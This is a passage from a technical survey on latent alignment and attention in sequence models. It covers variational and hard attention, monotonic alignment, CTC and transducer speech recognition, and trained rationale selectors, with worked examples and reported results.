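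The bound can be very loose. In the example, $c$ is about 1.9, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The actual difference is 0.18.

In practice, the two models differ little when the attention weights are concentrated on one position, but they can differ more when the weights are spread over several. In speech recognition, *A study of latent monotonic attention variants* (2021) reports that soft attention often focuses almost entirely on a single frame of the recording.

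Attention is often described as an expected value over a latent position. *Structured Attention Networks* (2017) defines the context vector this way, and Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention*, derive the Transformer's formula the same way. This description is correct for the vector that a head outputs, because that vector is linear in the attention weights. But the decoder then passes the vector through nonlinear layers and a softmax, so the word's probability is generally not an average over positions.

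The same caution applies to newer theory. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) interprets attention weights as the probabilities of a latent source position, noting that they are nonnegative and sum to one. Any softmax output has those properties, however later layers use it. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) constructs a Transformer layer whose attention weights equal the posterior in a simple model, where each token depends on an earlier one at an unknown distance. So attention weights can be true posteriors for data of that kind, but this doesn't mean they are in a translation model.

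### Training with the exact sum

The most direct way to train a latent alignment model is to maximize the log of $p_{\text{latent}}$, also called the log marginal likelihood, for every word of the reference translation. For a whole sentence, this seems to require a sum over every combination of positions. Wu and colleagues show that swapping the sum and the product, as in IBM Model 1, still works when each prediction also depends on the target prefix:

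$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \; p(y_i \mid z_i{=}j, \, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \, x)$$

This is exact as long as the position chosen at one step has no effect on later steps, except through the word itself. Many decoders break this condition with input feeding, in which the source vector used at one step becomes an input to the next. Deng and colleagues' decoder does pass source information forward, but it passes the weighted average of the vectors, which is the same whichever position $z$ picks. The sum therefore still factors. (If alignments may only move forward through the source, dynamic programming can handle some dependence between steps.)

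The remaining problem is the amount of computation, because each source position needs its own softmax over the vocabulary, which may contain tens of thousands of words. Wu and colleagues considered this unworkable for translation and tested the method on tasks that map one string of characters to another, such as transliterating names, where it outperformed soft attention.

In *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018) reduce computation by approximating the full sum over positions with a sum over only the six with the highest weights. Training took 20–30% longer than with soft attention, and BLEU rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on five translation tasks. On English to Vietnamese, where they could also compute the full sum, using six positions worked just as well.

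### Hard attention

Hard attention trains a latent alignment model on a lower bound that is easier to estimate. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

$$\log \mathbb{E}[f(x, z)_y] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log f(x, z)_y]$$

To estimate the right-hand side, we can draw one position at random according to the weights and run $f$ once. Training then needs the gradient of an average over random draws, which is

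$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log f(x, z)_y + (\log f(x, z)_y - B)\, \nabla \log p(z)\big]$$

The first term improves the prediction from the drawn position. The second makes that position more probable if it predicted the word better than a baseline $B$, and less probable if it did worse. A good baseline makes estimates from single draws less noisy without changing their average.

In the example, the log-probability of "around" is $\log 0.55 = -0.60$. The bound is the average of $\log 0.98$ and $\log 0.12$, which is −1.07 and corresponds to a probability of 0.34. The vector at *dich* predicts "around" poorly, and the logarithm makes its low probability pull the average down sharply. The gap closes if all the weight moves to one position, so training on this bound favors concentrated weights whether or not they are on the right word.

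### Variational attention

Deng and colleagues' own method, variational attention, uses a tighter bound. Let $q$ be any distribution over source positions. Then

$$\log p_{\text{latent}}(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\log f(x, z)_y] - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \alpha)$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The first term is high when $q$ favors positions that predict the word well, and the KL term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the prior weights $\alpha$. If $q$ equals $\alpha$, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to hard attention. If $q$ equals the posterior, the bound is exact. For "around", the results are:

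| Weight that $q$ gives *herum* | Lower bound | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the prior, as in hard attention) | −1.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | −0.63 | 0.53 |
| 0.89 (the posterior) | −0.60 | 0.55 |

Even an imperfect approximation of the posterior is thus much better than the prior. The same bound applies to other latent variables, including reasoning text.

Deng and colleagues train an inference network alongside the translator to approximate the posterior. The inference network runs one bidirectional LSTM over the source and another over the complete reference translation, then scores every pair of source and target positions. The reference is available only in training, so at test time the translator uses $\alpha$ alone.

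Training needs only one position per word, drawn from $q$. The baseline is the prediction that soft attention would make with the same weights. In the example, soft attention gives "around" a probability of 0.73. Drawing *herum* gives $\log(0.98/0.73) = +0.30$, so this part of the update makes *herum* more probable under $q$. Drawing *dich* gives $\log(0.12/0.73) = -1.81$ and makes *dich* less probable. The KL term pulls $q$ and $\alpha$ towards each other, so the translator learns to predict alignments that the inference network found with access to the reference translation.

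### Results on German to English

Deng and colleagues compared these methods on IWSLT 2014, a small German-English dataset, using LSTM translators with the same architecture. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives each reference token, so lower is better. Entropy measures how widely the prior weights are spread.

| Training method | Perplexity | BLEU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
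| Soft attention | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 |
| Exact sum | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 |
| Hard attention | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 |
| Variational attention | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 |
| Variational attention, one sampled position | 6.17 | 33.30 | 0.52 |

The exact sum gave reference tokens about 13% more probability than soft attention did. Hard attention did worse than soft attention, even though the version in the table averages over all positions instead of sampling them. Its worse result therefore comes mainly from the Jensen bound, not from sampling noise or from having a latent variable.

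If the entropies use natural logarithms, soft attention's weights were about as spread out as an even split over 3.5 positions, compared with 2.3 for the exact sum. Hard attention put nearly all its weight on one position but had the worst translations of the four methods, so concentrated weights don't show that an alignment is good.

Oddly, variational attention beat the exact sum, even though it maximizes only a lower bound on the same quantity. Deng and colleagues suggest that the inference network, which has access to the whole translation, gives $\alpha$ a better training signal.

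They also tried treating a trained soft-attention model as a latent-alignment model at test time, by averaging its predictions from the few positions with the most attention. Performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that soft attention often learns something close to a latent alignment model. Training a latent-alignment model and then using soft attention at test time worked badly.

On a larger English-German dataset, variational attention raised BLEU from 24.10 to 24.98. On answering questions about images, it fitted the data as well as the exact sum did, but its answers scored 58.44, compared with 58.93 for soft attention and 60.33 for the exact sum.

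### Do the gains come from alignment?

All of these scores measure how well a model predicts or translates, which doesn't depend on whether its alignment explains anything. A reviewer raised a related objection to Deng and colleagues' claim that latent alignment is more principled, replying that many parts of neural networks are useful whether or not anyone can treat them as latent variables. The reviewer argued that people use attention because it helps, and it happens to be interpretable too. People also interpret weights and activations, but that isn't a reason to make those latent. The reviewer added that the paper barely tested whether the alignments were more interpretable, and that in earlier work hard attention had sometimes produced better results with less interpretable alignments.

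The objection is fair. Good performance doesn't justify treating a latent variable as an explanation, since a latent alignment model could perform better for reasons unrelated to alignment. For example, its output is a mixture of several softmax distributions, which can represent patterns of word probabilities that a single softmax can't.

Shankar and colleagues tested this by training models with six positions and then translating with only the top one, which leaves a single softmax. From German to English, BLEU was 27.7 for soft attention, 29.0 with six positions and 28.4 with one. From English to German, the scores were 23.1, 24.7 and 24.5. So the mixture at test time accounts for only part of the gain. Better alignment didn't necessarily produce the rest, because the mixture could still have helped during training, when the models used all six positions.

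### When the right position is known

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, compared the three objectives on a task where they knew which part of the input determined the answer. Each input was a set of images, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird, while the others came from unrelated classes. The model had to identify which of the three was present. Vashisht and Ramaswamy counted how often the model both gave a high probability to the right label and put most of its attention on the right image.

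They ran the same comparison on HateXplain, a dataset in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. The scores are percentages:

| Task | Soft attention | Exact sum | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 images, 3 labels | 37.1 | 62.0 | 37.8 |
| 20 images, 3 labels | 23.8 | 47.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 images, many labels | 79.2 | 77.5 | 13.6 |
| 20 images, many labels | 67.0 | 66.5 | 1.7 |
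| HateXplain, separate word vectors | 4.6 | 22.6 | 2.7 |
| HateXplain, with self-attention | 9.2 | 19.2 | 23.4 |

The exact sum did much better than soft attention on four of the six tasks and slightly worse on the other two. Part of the explanation is that soft attention can predict well without concentrating its weight on the right image. Suppose a model puts half its weight on the right image and there are three equally common labels. With soft attention, the classifier can learn to recognize a half-strength car in a blend of images and give the right label a probability near 1. In the latent model, the other half of the weight is on images that contain no clue to the label, and the predictions from these images give the right label a probability of a third on average. The total is then at most about $0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67$, and the model can do better only by moving weight to the right image.

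This pressure depends on the other images being uninformative. In a translation encoder, the vector at *dich* may contain enough information about *herum* to predict "around". The latent model could then give "around" a high probability whether it put its weight on *dich* or *herum*.

The HateXplain results fit this concern. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy added self-attention, which mixes information between words, the exact sum's lead over soft attention fell from 18 points to 10. Its accuracy was also lower, at 44.7% against soft attention's 49.6%. These results come from only one dataset, and the score measures plausibility because people chose the marked words.

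### What the posterior explains

In a latent alignment model, the posterior describes the final step exactly. In the example, *herum* contributed 0.49 of the 0.55 probability of "around", or 89%. But a decoder that sums over positions never picks one, so 89% is *herum*'s share of the probability, not the chance that the model "used" it. The separate predictions also show that "around" would have had a probability of 0.98 if the model had put all its weight on *herum*, and 0.12 if it had put all its weight on *dich*.

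A position can have a large posterior probability even when it made no difference to the prediction. Suppose the prior puts 0.7 on one position and 0.3 on another, and the prefix has already settled the next word, so that both positions give it a probability of 0.9. The posterior is then also 0.7 and 0.3. An alignment drawn from this posterior will link the word to the first position, although moving all the weight to the second would leave the word's probability at 0.9. Anyone presenting a posterior alignment should therefore also report the probability that each position gives the word, because the alignment doesn't explain the word if these probabilities are nearly equal.

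The posterior also explains the word only in hindsight, since it can't be computed for "around" until that word is given. The decoder chooses "around" using the prior weights and the separate predictions. The posterior can still explain how the probability of the chosen word arose, but it would be a mistake to present the 0.89 as the model's focus while it was still choosing.

The inference network's alignments need more careful interpretation. Deng and colleagues show examples where they are better than the prior's, including one where the network correctly links "turning" to *verwandelt* and the prior does not. But the network takes the whole translation as input, including words after the one it is aligning. In their model, the position used for a word has no effect on later words once that word is fixed, so the exact posterior depends only on the source, the prefix and the word itself.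 A network that had learned this posterior perfectly would ignore later words, so if changing one of them changes the alignment for "turning", that change is not part of how the model produced "turning". To explain an output, it is better to compute the posterior from the model's own weights and predictions.

### Ways around the alignment

Shankar and colleagues note that, because of context mixing, even an exact posterior refers to encoder vectors rather than words. If the vector at *herum* also contains information from *um*, the posterior attributes all of that information to *herum*.

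Source information can also bypass the alignment through the decoder's state. In Deng and colleagues' model, $f$ receives this state together with the selected source vector. As in Moradi and colleagues' translator, the state contains source information from earlier steps, so *herum* could influence the second word while $z$ points to another position.

In the extreme case, a model learns to ignore its latent variable. *Improved Variational Neural Machine Translation* describes this problem, called posterior collapse, in translation models with a powerful decoder. It adds a term to the ELBO that favors keeping information in the latent variables. Those variables are not alignments, but alignments carry a similar risk, because training does little to improve the choice of vector when the decoder can predict the word without it.

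The natural way to check a posterior that points to *herum* would be to delete that word from the German while keeping the prefix fixed. Deng and colleagues report fit, translation quality and a few example alignments, but no such test.

### A Transformer version

A second reviewer wanted to see the method applied to a Transformer. Deng and colleagues had named the difficulty of doing this as a limitation, because the best translation models of the time performed the equivalent of about 150 attention queries per word. With a latent variable for each query, a source of only five tokens would allow $5^{150}$ combinations for a single word.

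*Investigation of Transformer-based Latent Attention Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Bahar, Makarov and Ney, 2020) avoided this by adding only one latent alignment per target word, at the end of the network. The prior is the average of the attention weights from the last decoder layer's heads. To predict from position $j$, the model combines the encoder vector at $j$ with the decoder's final state and the previous target word, then applies a softmax. It sums these predictions over the six positions with the highest weights. The model keeps all of its ordinary soft attention below this step.

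They trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and English and 14.1 million for Chinese and English. Average BLEU gains ranged from 0.1 for English to German to 0.7 for English to Chinese, and the model ran about 2.7 times slower than the plain Transformer on one processor. The effect on alignment was larger. These are alignment error rates in percent on German-English, leaving out the end-of-sentence token and the full stop:

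| Model | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 71.4 | 57.1 |
| Transformer with latent alignment | 57.8 | 54.8 |

The advantage in the last layer is partly due to where Bahar and colleagues placed the latent variable. Training gave that layer's weights a direct role in the output, so they became more like an alignment. When the weights were averaged over all layers, the plain Transformer was only 2.3 points behind. Recurrent models did better than either, with an AER of 51.5% for soft attention and 49.0% with latent alignment. Bahar and colleagues observe that better alignments did not lead to better translations, and ask whether a high-quality alignment matters for translation at all.

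The bypass also carries more source information in this design, because the decoder's final state has already been through six layers of cross-attention. The model may therefore need little from the vector at position $j$. One of their experiments suggests the same. On Chinese to English, they took the prior from each of the six decoder layers in turn, and BLEU on one test set ranged only from 23.4 to 24.2, compared with 24.1 for the plain Transformer. If the choice of position were crucial, we would expect BLEU to depend more on which layer supplied the weights.

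The position matters to some extent. When a model trained on six positions translated German to English using only the top one, BLEU fell from 32.2 to 30.7. But using one position also removes the mixture of softmaxes, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

Bahar and colleagues attribute their high AER partly to the prior not depending on the current target word. Their model already computes what is needed to fix this. Multiplying each position's weight by the probability that that position gives the chosen word, then normalizing, would give the posterior over the six positions. *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning* builds this idea into a translator that sums over positions at the output and passes the posterior alignment to the next step, so the alignment affects later words. The method improved both translation and alignment accuracy.

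### Posterior alignments without a latent variable

Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, call any alignment that takes the current output word into account "posterior", whether or not it is computed with Bayes' rule. To a trained Transformer they add a small attention module that takes the decoder's state and the word just chosen as input. They keep the Transformer fixed and train the module to reproduce merged input-side alignments like those of Chen and colleagues. The module aligned words more accurately than the best earlier method of its kind on seven of ten translation tasks.

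These probabilities are not shares of the translator's output probability. Removing the module would not change ordinary translation, so its alignments have the same weakness as those of the other added layers.

The exception is translation with a required dictionary. Suppose a user requires the system to translate *herum* as "about". To decide where in the sentence to place "about", Chatterjee and colleagues multiply the translator's probability for the word by the module's probability that it aligns with *herum*. The alignment is therefore part of the decision and helps explain the position of "about", though not the choice of the words around it.

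## Limiting each output word to one source position

In Deng and colleagues' latent alignment model, the source positions behind successive words are independent once the prefix is fixed. In many tasks, however, these positions follow an order. A speech recognizer writes words in the order people spoke them, and the letters of an inflected word mostly follow the letters of its dictionary form. A model for such a task can use a monotonic alignment, which is a path through the source with one position per output token and no backward moves.

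### Summing over left-to-right paths

The ban on backward moves makes each position depend on the one before it, so the sum over alignments no longer splits into a separate sum for each word. A forward recursion computes it instead. Let $F_i(j)$ be the probability that the model writes the first $i$ target tokens and aligns the $i$-th with source position $j$. Then

$$F_1(j) = p(z_1{=}j)\; p(y_1 \mid z_1{=}j)$$

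$$F_i(j) = p(y_i \mid z_i{=}j) \sum_{k=1}^{j} p(z_i{=}j \mid z_{i-1}{=}k)\; F_{i-1}(k)$$

and the probability of the whole output is $\sum_j F_m(j)$. Every probability here also depends on the source and the target prefix, which the formulas leave out. The inner sum stops at $k = j$ because a path can't have come from further right.

The recursion is exact only if the next word doesn't depend on earlier positions, though it may depend on the current position and the prefix. $F_{i-1}(k)$ adds together all the paths that reach position $k$, so it can't be used for a model whose next prediction depends on which path was taken. *A Neural Transducer* (2015) describes such a model, which therefore can't be trained with the exact sum.

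In an invented example, a model translates the source tokens *um dich herum* as "around you". Two target tokens and three source positions allow nine alignments, six of which never move backwards. The model starts at *um*, *dich* or *herum* with probability 0.5, 0.1 or 0.4. After *um* it stays with probability 0.2, moves to *dich* with 0.6 and to *herum* with 0.2. After *dich* it stays with probability 0.75 and moves to *herum* with 0.25. After *herum* it has to stay.

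| | *um* | *dich* | *herum* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "around" at this position | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| $F_1$ | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.360 | 0.770 |
| Probability of "you" at this position | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| $F_2$ | 0.008 | 0.223 | 0.044 | 0.275 |

For example, the entry for *dich* in the last row is $0.9 \times (0.6 \times 0.400 + 0.75 \times 0.010) = 0.223$. Listing the six paths and adding their probabilities also gives 0.275. The recursion saves little computation here, but the saving grows quickly with sentence length. With twenty source and twenty target tokens, there are about 69 billion left-to-right alignments, and the recursion needs about 4,000 transitions.

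One of the three forbidden alignments links "around" to *herum* and then "you" to *dich*, which many annotators would accept. The constraint also affects the posterior for "around". It is 52% *um* and 47% *herum* when the model has written only that word, but becomes 84% *um* and 13% *herum* after the model writes "you", because a path that had reached *herum* could not go back to *dich*. To explain why the model wrote "around", we should use the first pair of figures, because the second depends on a word the model had not yet written.

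### Shifting and emitting

Yu, Buys and Blunsom (2016), in *Online Segment to Segment Neural Transduction*, built the path from two moves. At each source position the model either emits a word or shifts one token to the right. If $e_{ij}$ is the probability of emitting the $i$-th word at position $j$, the probability of moving from $k$ to $j$ is

$$p(z_i{=}j \mid z_{i-1}{=}k) = e_{ij} \prod_{l=k}^{j-1} (1 - e_{il}) \quad \text{for } j \ge k$$

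and zero for $j < k$. The transitions in the example follow this rule, with emission probabilities for "you" of 0.2 at *um*, 0.75 at *dich* and 1 at *herum*. To satisfy the condition for exactness, Yu and colleagues kept the two recurrent networks apart: one reads only the source and the other only the target prefix.

The model was trained to shorten the first sentence of a news article into a headline. It scored 30.27 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, against 29.25 for soft attention. A simpler version, with the same emission probability everywhere, scored 27.05. The full model inflected 95.32% of words correctly, just below the 95.64% earlier work reported for soft attention.

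The summaries also contain reorderings. The model turned "industrial production in france" into "france industrial output", although its path can't move backwards. It can do this by writing "france" from an earlier position, whose vector already contains information about the later word, or by moving ahead to "france" and writing all three words from there. Either way, at least one link points to a source word that doesn't correspond to the output word, though the link still shows which vector the model used.

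How much that vector can contain depends on the encoder. Yu and colleagues' best model reads the source in both directions, but they also tried an encoder that reads only from left to right. This guarantees that the probability of a word at position $j$ depends only on the prefix and source tokens 1 to $j$. Later tokens can only affect which path the search selects. The left-to-right encoder barely lowered the score on headlines (from 30.27 to 30.15), but accuracy on inflection fell from 95.32% to 87.85%.

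### Where left-to-right order holds

Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, isolated the effect of the constraint. They started from Wu and colleagues' exact sum over unrestricted alignments and set the probability of every backward move to zero, which adds no parameters. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Soft attention | Exact sum, any order | Exact sum, left to right |
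|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, accuracy | 92.9 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Pronunciation, words wrong | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

A version with extra parameters for the moves lowered the pronunciation error to 28.2% but left the inflection score at 94.4%. On transliterating names, it scored 40.8%, against 40.4% for soft attention. Earlier monotonic models had done worse than soft attention on these tasks. Wu and Cotterell attribute this to training on fixed alignments from a separate aligner, which left the models unable to recover from a bad alignment.

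The gains are modest, perhaps because the unrestricted model had already learned to move from left to right. Wu and colleagues found crossing links in its output for 103 of about 113,000 words from a large pronunciation dictionary. The model got 64% of those words wrong, compared with 15% of the rest. Counting crossing links is an easy way to check whether a task suits the constraint.

A left-to-right alignment doesn't fit the Pingelapese verb *mejr*, which becomes *mejmejr* in this Micronesian language. The natural alignment covers *mej*, then returns to the start and covers the whole word. A left-to-right model can still produce the right letters if the vector at *j* or *r* also encodes the earlier letters, but then its alignment won't show the repetition. The same problem arises in translation whenever the two languages order their words differently.

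The decoding method also affects whether each output word can be traced to one source position. The sum can be computed exactly in training, when the output is known, but in decoding each new token changes all later probabilities, so no recursion can find the best output exactly. Yu and colleagues search for the best path and output together, so each output word comes from the vector at one position. Wu and Cotterell choose the letter with the highest total probability over all positions, so their method never selects a single position.

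The constraint is a sensible default for spelling, inflection and pronunciation because the vocabulary is small enough for a separate prediction at every position and the order rarely changes.

### Speech: CTC and transducers

A recording has many more frames (short slices of sound) than its transcript has letters. Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, gives every frame either a token or a blank. To read off the output, merge neighboring repeats and delete the blanks. Writing a blank as "–", the six frames "– y y o – u" and "y – o o u –" both become "you". *CTC-DRO* (2025) lists the two assumptions behind this: the tokens come in the same order as the sound, and there are no more tokens than frames. With $\pi$ for a labelling of the $T$ frames,

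$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ that reduces to } y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) notes that a recursion like the one above computes this sum in time proportional to the number of frames times the output length. CTC predicts each frame's label without using the other labels, so it ignores the target prefix. A transducer adds a small network that reads the prefix, and its blank acts as a shift that moves the model to the next frame. The sum can still be computed exactly because the prefix network receives the earlier tokens but not the frames at which the model emitted them.

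Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Aligner-Encoders*, compared these methods on recordings of audiobooks, using nearly identical encoders. The figures are the percentage of words wrong:

| Model | Clean speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Transducer | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The transducer's alignment therefore comes at no cost in accuracy here, while CTC does somewhat worse than attention.

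### Accurate in time, or faithful?

Most recent tests of these alignments compare them with word boundaries that people marked in the recording. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) did this for a widely used CTC model on 11,025 words of read English. The median word started 33 milliseconds late and ended 26 milliseconds early, and 67% of the frames inside it were blank. Training rewards the model for getting the tokens in the right order, wherever in the word it emits them. The speech synthesis system *CTC-TTS* (2026) therefore uses CTC alignments only to group sounds with their text, not as exact boundaries.

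Zolkepli then trained another model, Whisper, to predict boundaries from 47 hours of human-marked speech, and reached an average error of 11.6 milliseconds on one standard test. That is very accurate, but the model times a transcript that someone supplies, so its boundaries don't explain why any recognizer wrote those words.

Streaming recognizers, which transcribe while the speaker is still talking, are much further off. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, compared each model's own alignment with one from gradients. They measured how sensitive each token's probability was to each input frame and then found the best left-to-right path through those scores. These are average boundary errors in milliseconds on spontaneous speech:

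| Model | Own alignment | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet CTC | 99 | 117 |
| Parakeet transducer | 93 | 147 |
| Streaming FastConformer, CTC | 366 | 158 |
| Streaming FastConformer, transducer | 331 | 189 |

The encoder causes much of the delay. Zeyer and colleagues took gradients at several depths of the streaming CTC model. The boundaries were on average 80 milliseconds early at the input and 274 milliseconds late at the encoder's output, so the encoder had moved the information to later positions. The model's own alignment can therefore correctly identify the encoder vector that produced a word and still misplace the sound by a third of a second.

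Encoders can move information much further than that. Stooke and colleagues trained one to put everything needed for the $i$-th token into its $i$-th vector, and it did most of the rearranging in one or two of its 17 layers. It also learned to transcribe recordings played backwards. In *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024) found that an attention model's encoder reversed the order of the recording in 12 of 13 training runs, though nothing in the training required it. This never happened when they added a CTC loss. CTC thus seems to preserve the order in practice, but it doesn't keep the information about each sound at its original position.

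None of these comparisons tests whether a word depended on the sound at its aligned position. Testing that requires removing the sound. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced the part of a recording that contained a spoken number and checked whether the model still wrote it. They chose numbers because they can rarely be guessed from the surrounding words. They tested eleven recognizers, including a transducer, and the ones with the highest benchmark scores sometimes wrote the missing number. In some cases, adding audio to the end of a clip also changed how a model transcribed an earlier part.

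Lebryk and colleagues studied models that had overfitted to public benchmarks, so their results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary recordings. The results are still a reason for caution about alignments, because a CTC model or transducer has to emit every token at some frame. A number it produced without evidence from the audio would therefore get a time stamp like any other word. One could test for this directly by silencing the frames around where the model emitted the word, silencing an equally long stretch elsewhere instead, and comparing the effects on the word's probability.

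### A translator that writes its own alignment

*An Operation Sequence Model for Explainable Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, Saunders and Byrne, 2018) describes a model that moves through the source from left to right but can still reorder words. The model is an ordinary Transformer trained to write a list of operations instead of a sentence. One operation moves a read head to the next source token. Others insert a target word, set a marker in the target sentence, or jump to the next marker on the left or right. Each target word aligns with the source token under the read head when the model inserts it.

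In the main example, the source is *2000 hr の 安定 動作 を 確認 し た* and the translation is "stable operation of 2000 hr was confirmed". The model produces these seven words in 21 operations. It sets a marker and writes "2000 hr" to the right of it, jumps back to write "of", and jumps back again to write "stable operation". It then jumps forward twice to the end and writes "was confirmed".

Translation quality was close to that of a plain Transformer: 28.8 BLEU against 28.1 from Japanese, 38.4 against 37.5 from Portuguese, and 37.1 against 37.6 from Spanish. The alignment error rate on Japanese was 21.5%, compared with 63.7% for the attention weights of a recurrent model. The model was trained on alignments from GIZA++, so the alignment isn't a latent variable here. GIZA++ also produced the reference links for the error rate, which means that 21.5% measures how well the model imitates GIZA++.

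Stahlberg and colleagues call the operation sequence "self-explanatory", adding that it "does not explain an underlying NMT system". Changing the operations by hand shows why the second remark is important. The jumps determine the order of the words in the translation. Without the two forward jumps, the same words come out as "stable operation was confirmed of 2000 hr". The read-head moves define the alignment and determine when the translation may end, but they don't directly affect the words already written. In the example, "confirmed" aligns with *し*, a form of the verb "to do", and no word aligns with *確認* ("confirmation"). If we postpone one read-head move until after "confirmed", that word aligns with *確認* instead, and the English sentence stays exactly the same.

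The read-head moves could still affect the words that follow, because the model reads its earlier operations as part of the prefix. A tester could check this by adding or removing a read-head move in the prefix and letting the model continue. If the model then translated the token at the new position, the written alignment would be guiding its choice of words, whereas an unchanged translation would suggest that the alignment mostly describes the output. Stahlberg and colleagues report no such test, but they found one attention head whose focus moved one token to the right at each read-head move, which suggests that the model keeps track of the position.

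Even a positive result would not show that a word came from its aligned token alone. The link from "confirmed" to *し* cannot fully explain the output word, since *し* occurs with many Japanese verbs and the meaning is in *確認*. That meaning can reach the decoder through context mixing in the encoder or through cross-attention to *確認* itself. Another head that Stahlberg and colleagues examined attended to the three tokens to the right of the read head, which the written alignment had not reached yet.

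## Training a model to select its own rationale

In a latent alignment model, the encoder mixes the source words before the model picks a position, so a link to one word doesn't rule out influence from the others. In the review-rating system of Lei and colleagues, the selector deletes words before the predictor receives the text, so the deleted words can't be mixed into the predictor's vectors.

### The objective

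Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector keeps word $t$ and 0 if it drops it. The selector defines a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over selections, and the predictor gives the probability of the label $y$ from $x \odot z$, the text with the dropped words blanked out. In its general form, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid x \odot z) - \lambda |z|\big]$$

The first term rewards selections that predict the label well, and the second penalizes each kept word by $\lambda$. Lei and colleagues used squared error instead of the log-probability because their labels were numerical ratings. They also penalized every switch between kept and dropped words, which favors phrases over scattered words.

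This is the same kind of lower bound as in hard attention, except that $z$ can now be any subset of the words. The average beer review has 145 words, which allows about $4 \times 10^{43}$ selections, too many to sum over.

### Training through a discrete choice

Lei and colleagues sampled a few selections for each review. Gradients can't pass through a sampled choice, so they used the score-function gradient, which also trains hard attention to choose positions. It makes selections with a low loss (prediction error plus penalties) more probable relative to those with a high loss. The gradient estimate is noisy because each selection gets a single loss value, which doesn't show which of the kept words helped.

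Bastings, Aziz and Titov, in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 that often lands exactly on either end. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters $a$ and $b$. The selector computes these for each word. A uniform random number $u$ then becomes a value for $z$ in three steps:

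$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r - l)k, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, t))$$

The second step stretches the range from $(0, 1)$ to $(l, r)$, for example $(-0.1, 1.1)$, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With $a = b = 0.5$, a draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $t = -0.06$, so $z$ is 0 and the model drops the word. A draw of 0.5 gives $z = 0.575$, and a draw of 0.9 gives $t = 1.08$, so $z$ is 1. With these parameters, the model drops the word 16% of the time, keeps it fully 21% of the time, and keeps it at reduced strength otherwise.

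All the randomness is in $u$, so when $z$ is between 0 and 1, the gradient flows from the prediction through $z$ to $a$ and $b$. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, $1 - \big(1 - (\tfrac{-l}{r-l})^a\big)^b$, so the expected number of kept words can be computed without sampling. Training can then adjust $\lambda$ automatically to reach a chosen length, such as 13% of the text. The drawback is that some words reach the predictor only partly masked, and the degree of masking could itself carry information that a reader of the rationale doesn't see.

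Another way to train the selector is the straight-through estimator, which makes a hard choice when computing the prediction but uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to update the weights. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses Lei and colleagues' two-network design, combined with this estimator.

### Results on beer reviews

Both teams tested their systems on beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. The ratings of different aspects correlate strongly, at 63.5% on average, so a model could predict the rating for smell from praise of the taste. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of reviews with weaker correlations. For about 1,000 test reviews, annotators had marked which sentences concern which aspect. The table gives the percentage of selected words that fell in the right sentences, when each method selected 13–14% of the words for look and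 7% for the other two:

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Kumaraswamy selector | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These scores are excellent for models trained without marked rationales, but they measure only plausibility. The measure is also coarse, because any word or punctuation mark in the right sentence counts as correct.

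Selecting words can also reduce accuracy. On movie-review sentences with five levels of sentiment, a model that read everything classified 47.4% of the test sentences correctly. The Kumaraswamy selector, which kept about 40% of the text, got 45.8% right, and a selector that sampled yes-or-no choices got 42.2%.

Bastings and colleagues also used their distribution for attention between two sentences, where the task was to judge whether the second follows from the first. Unlike softmax, the distribution can set attention weights to exactly zero, which removes those links entirely. Only 8.5% of the weights were above zero, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary attention, at 85.5% against 86.5%.

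### What the selection guarantees

The predictor can't use a dropped word, but the selector read that word, and it may have determined which others the selector kept.
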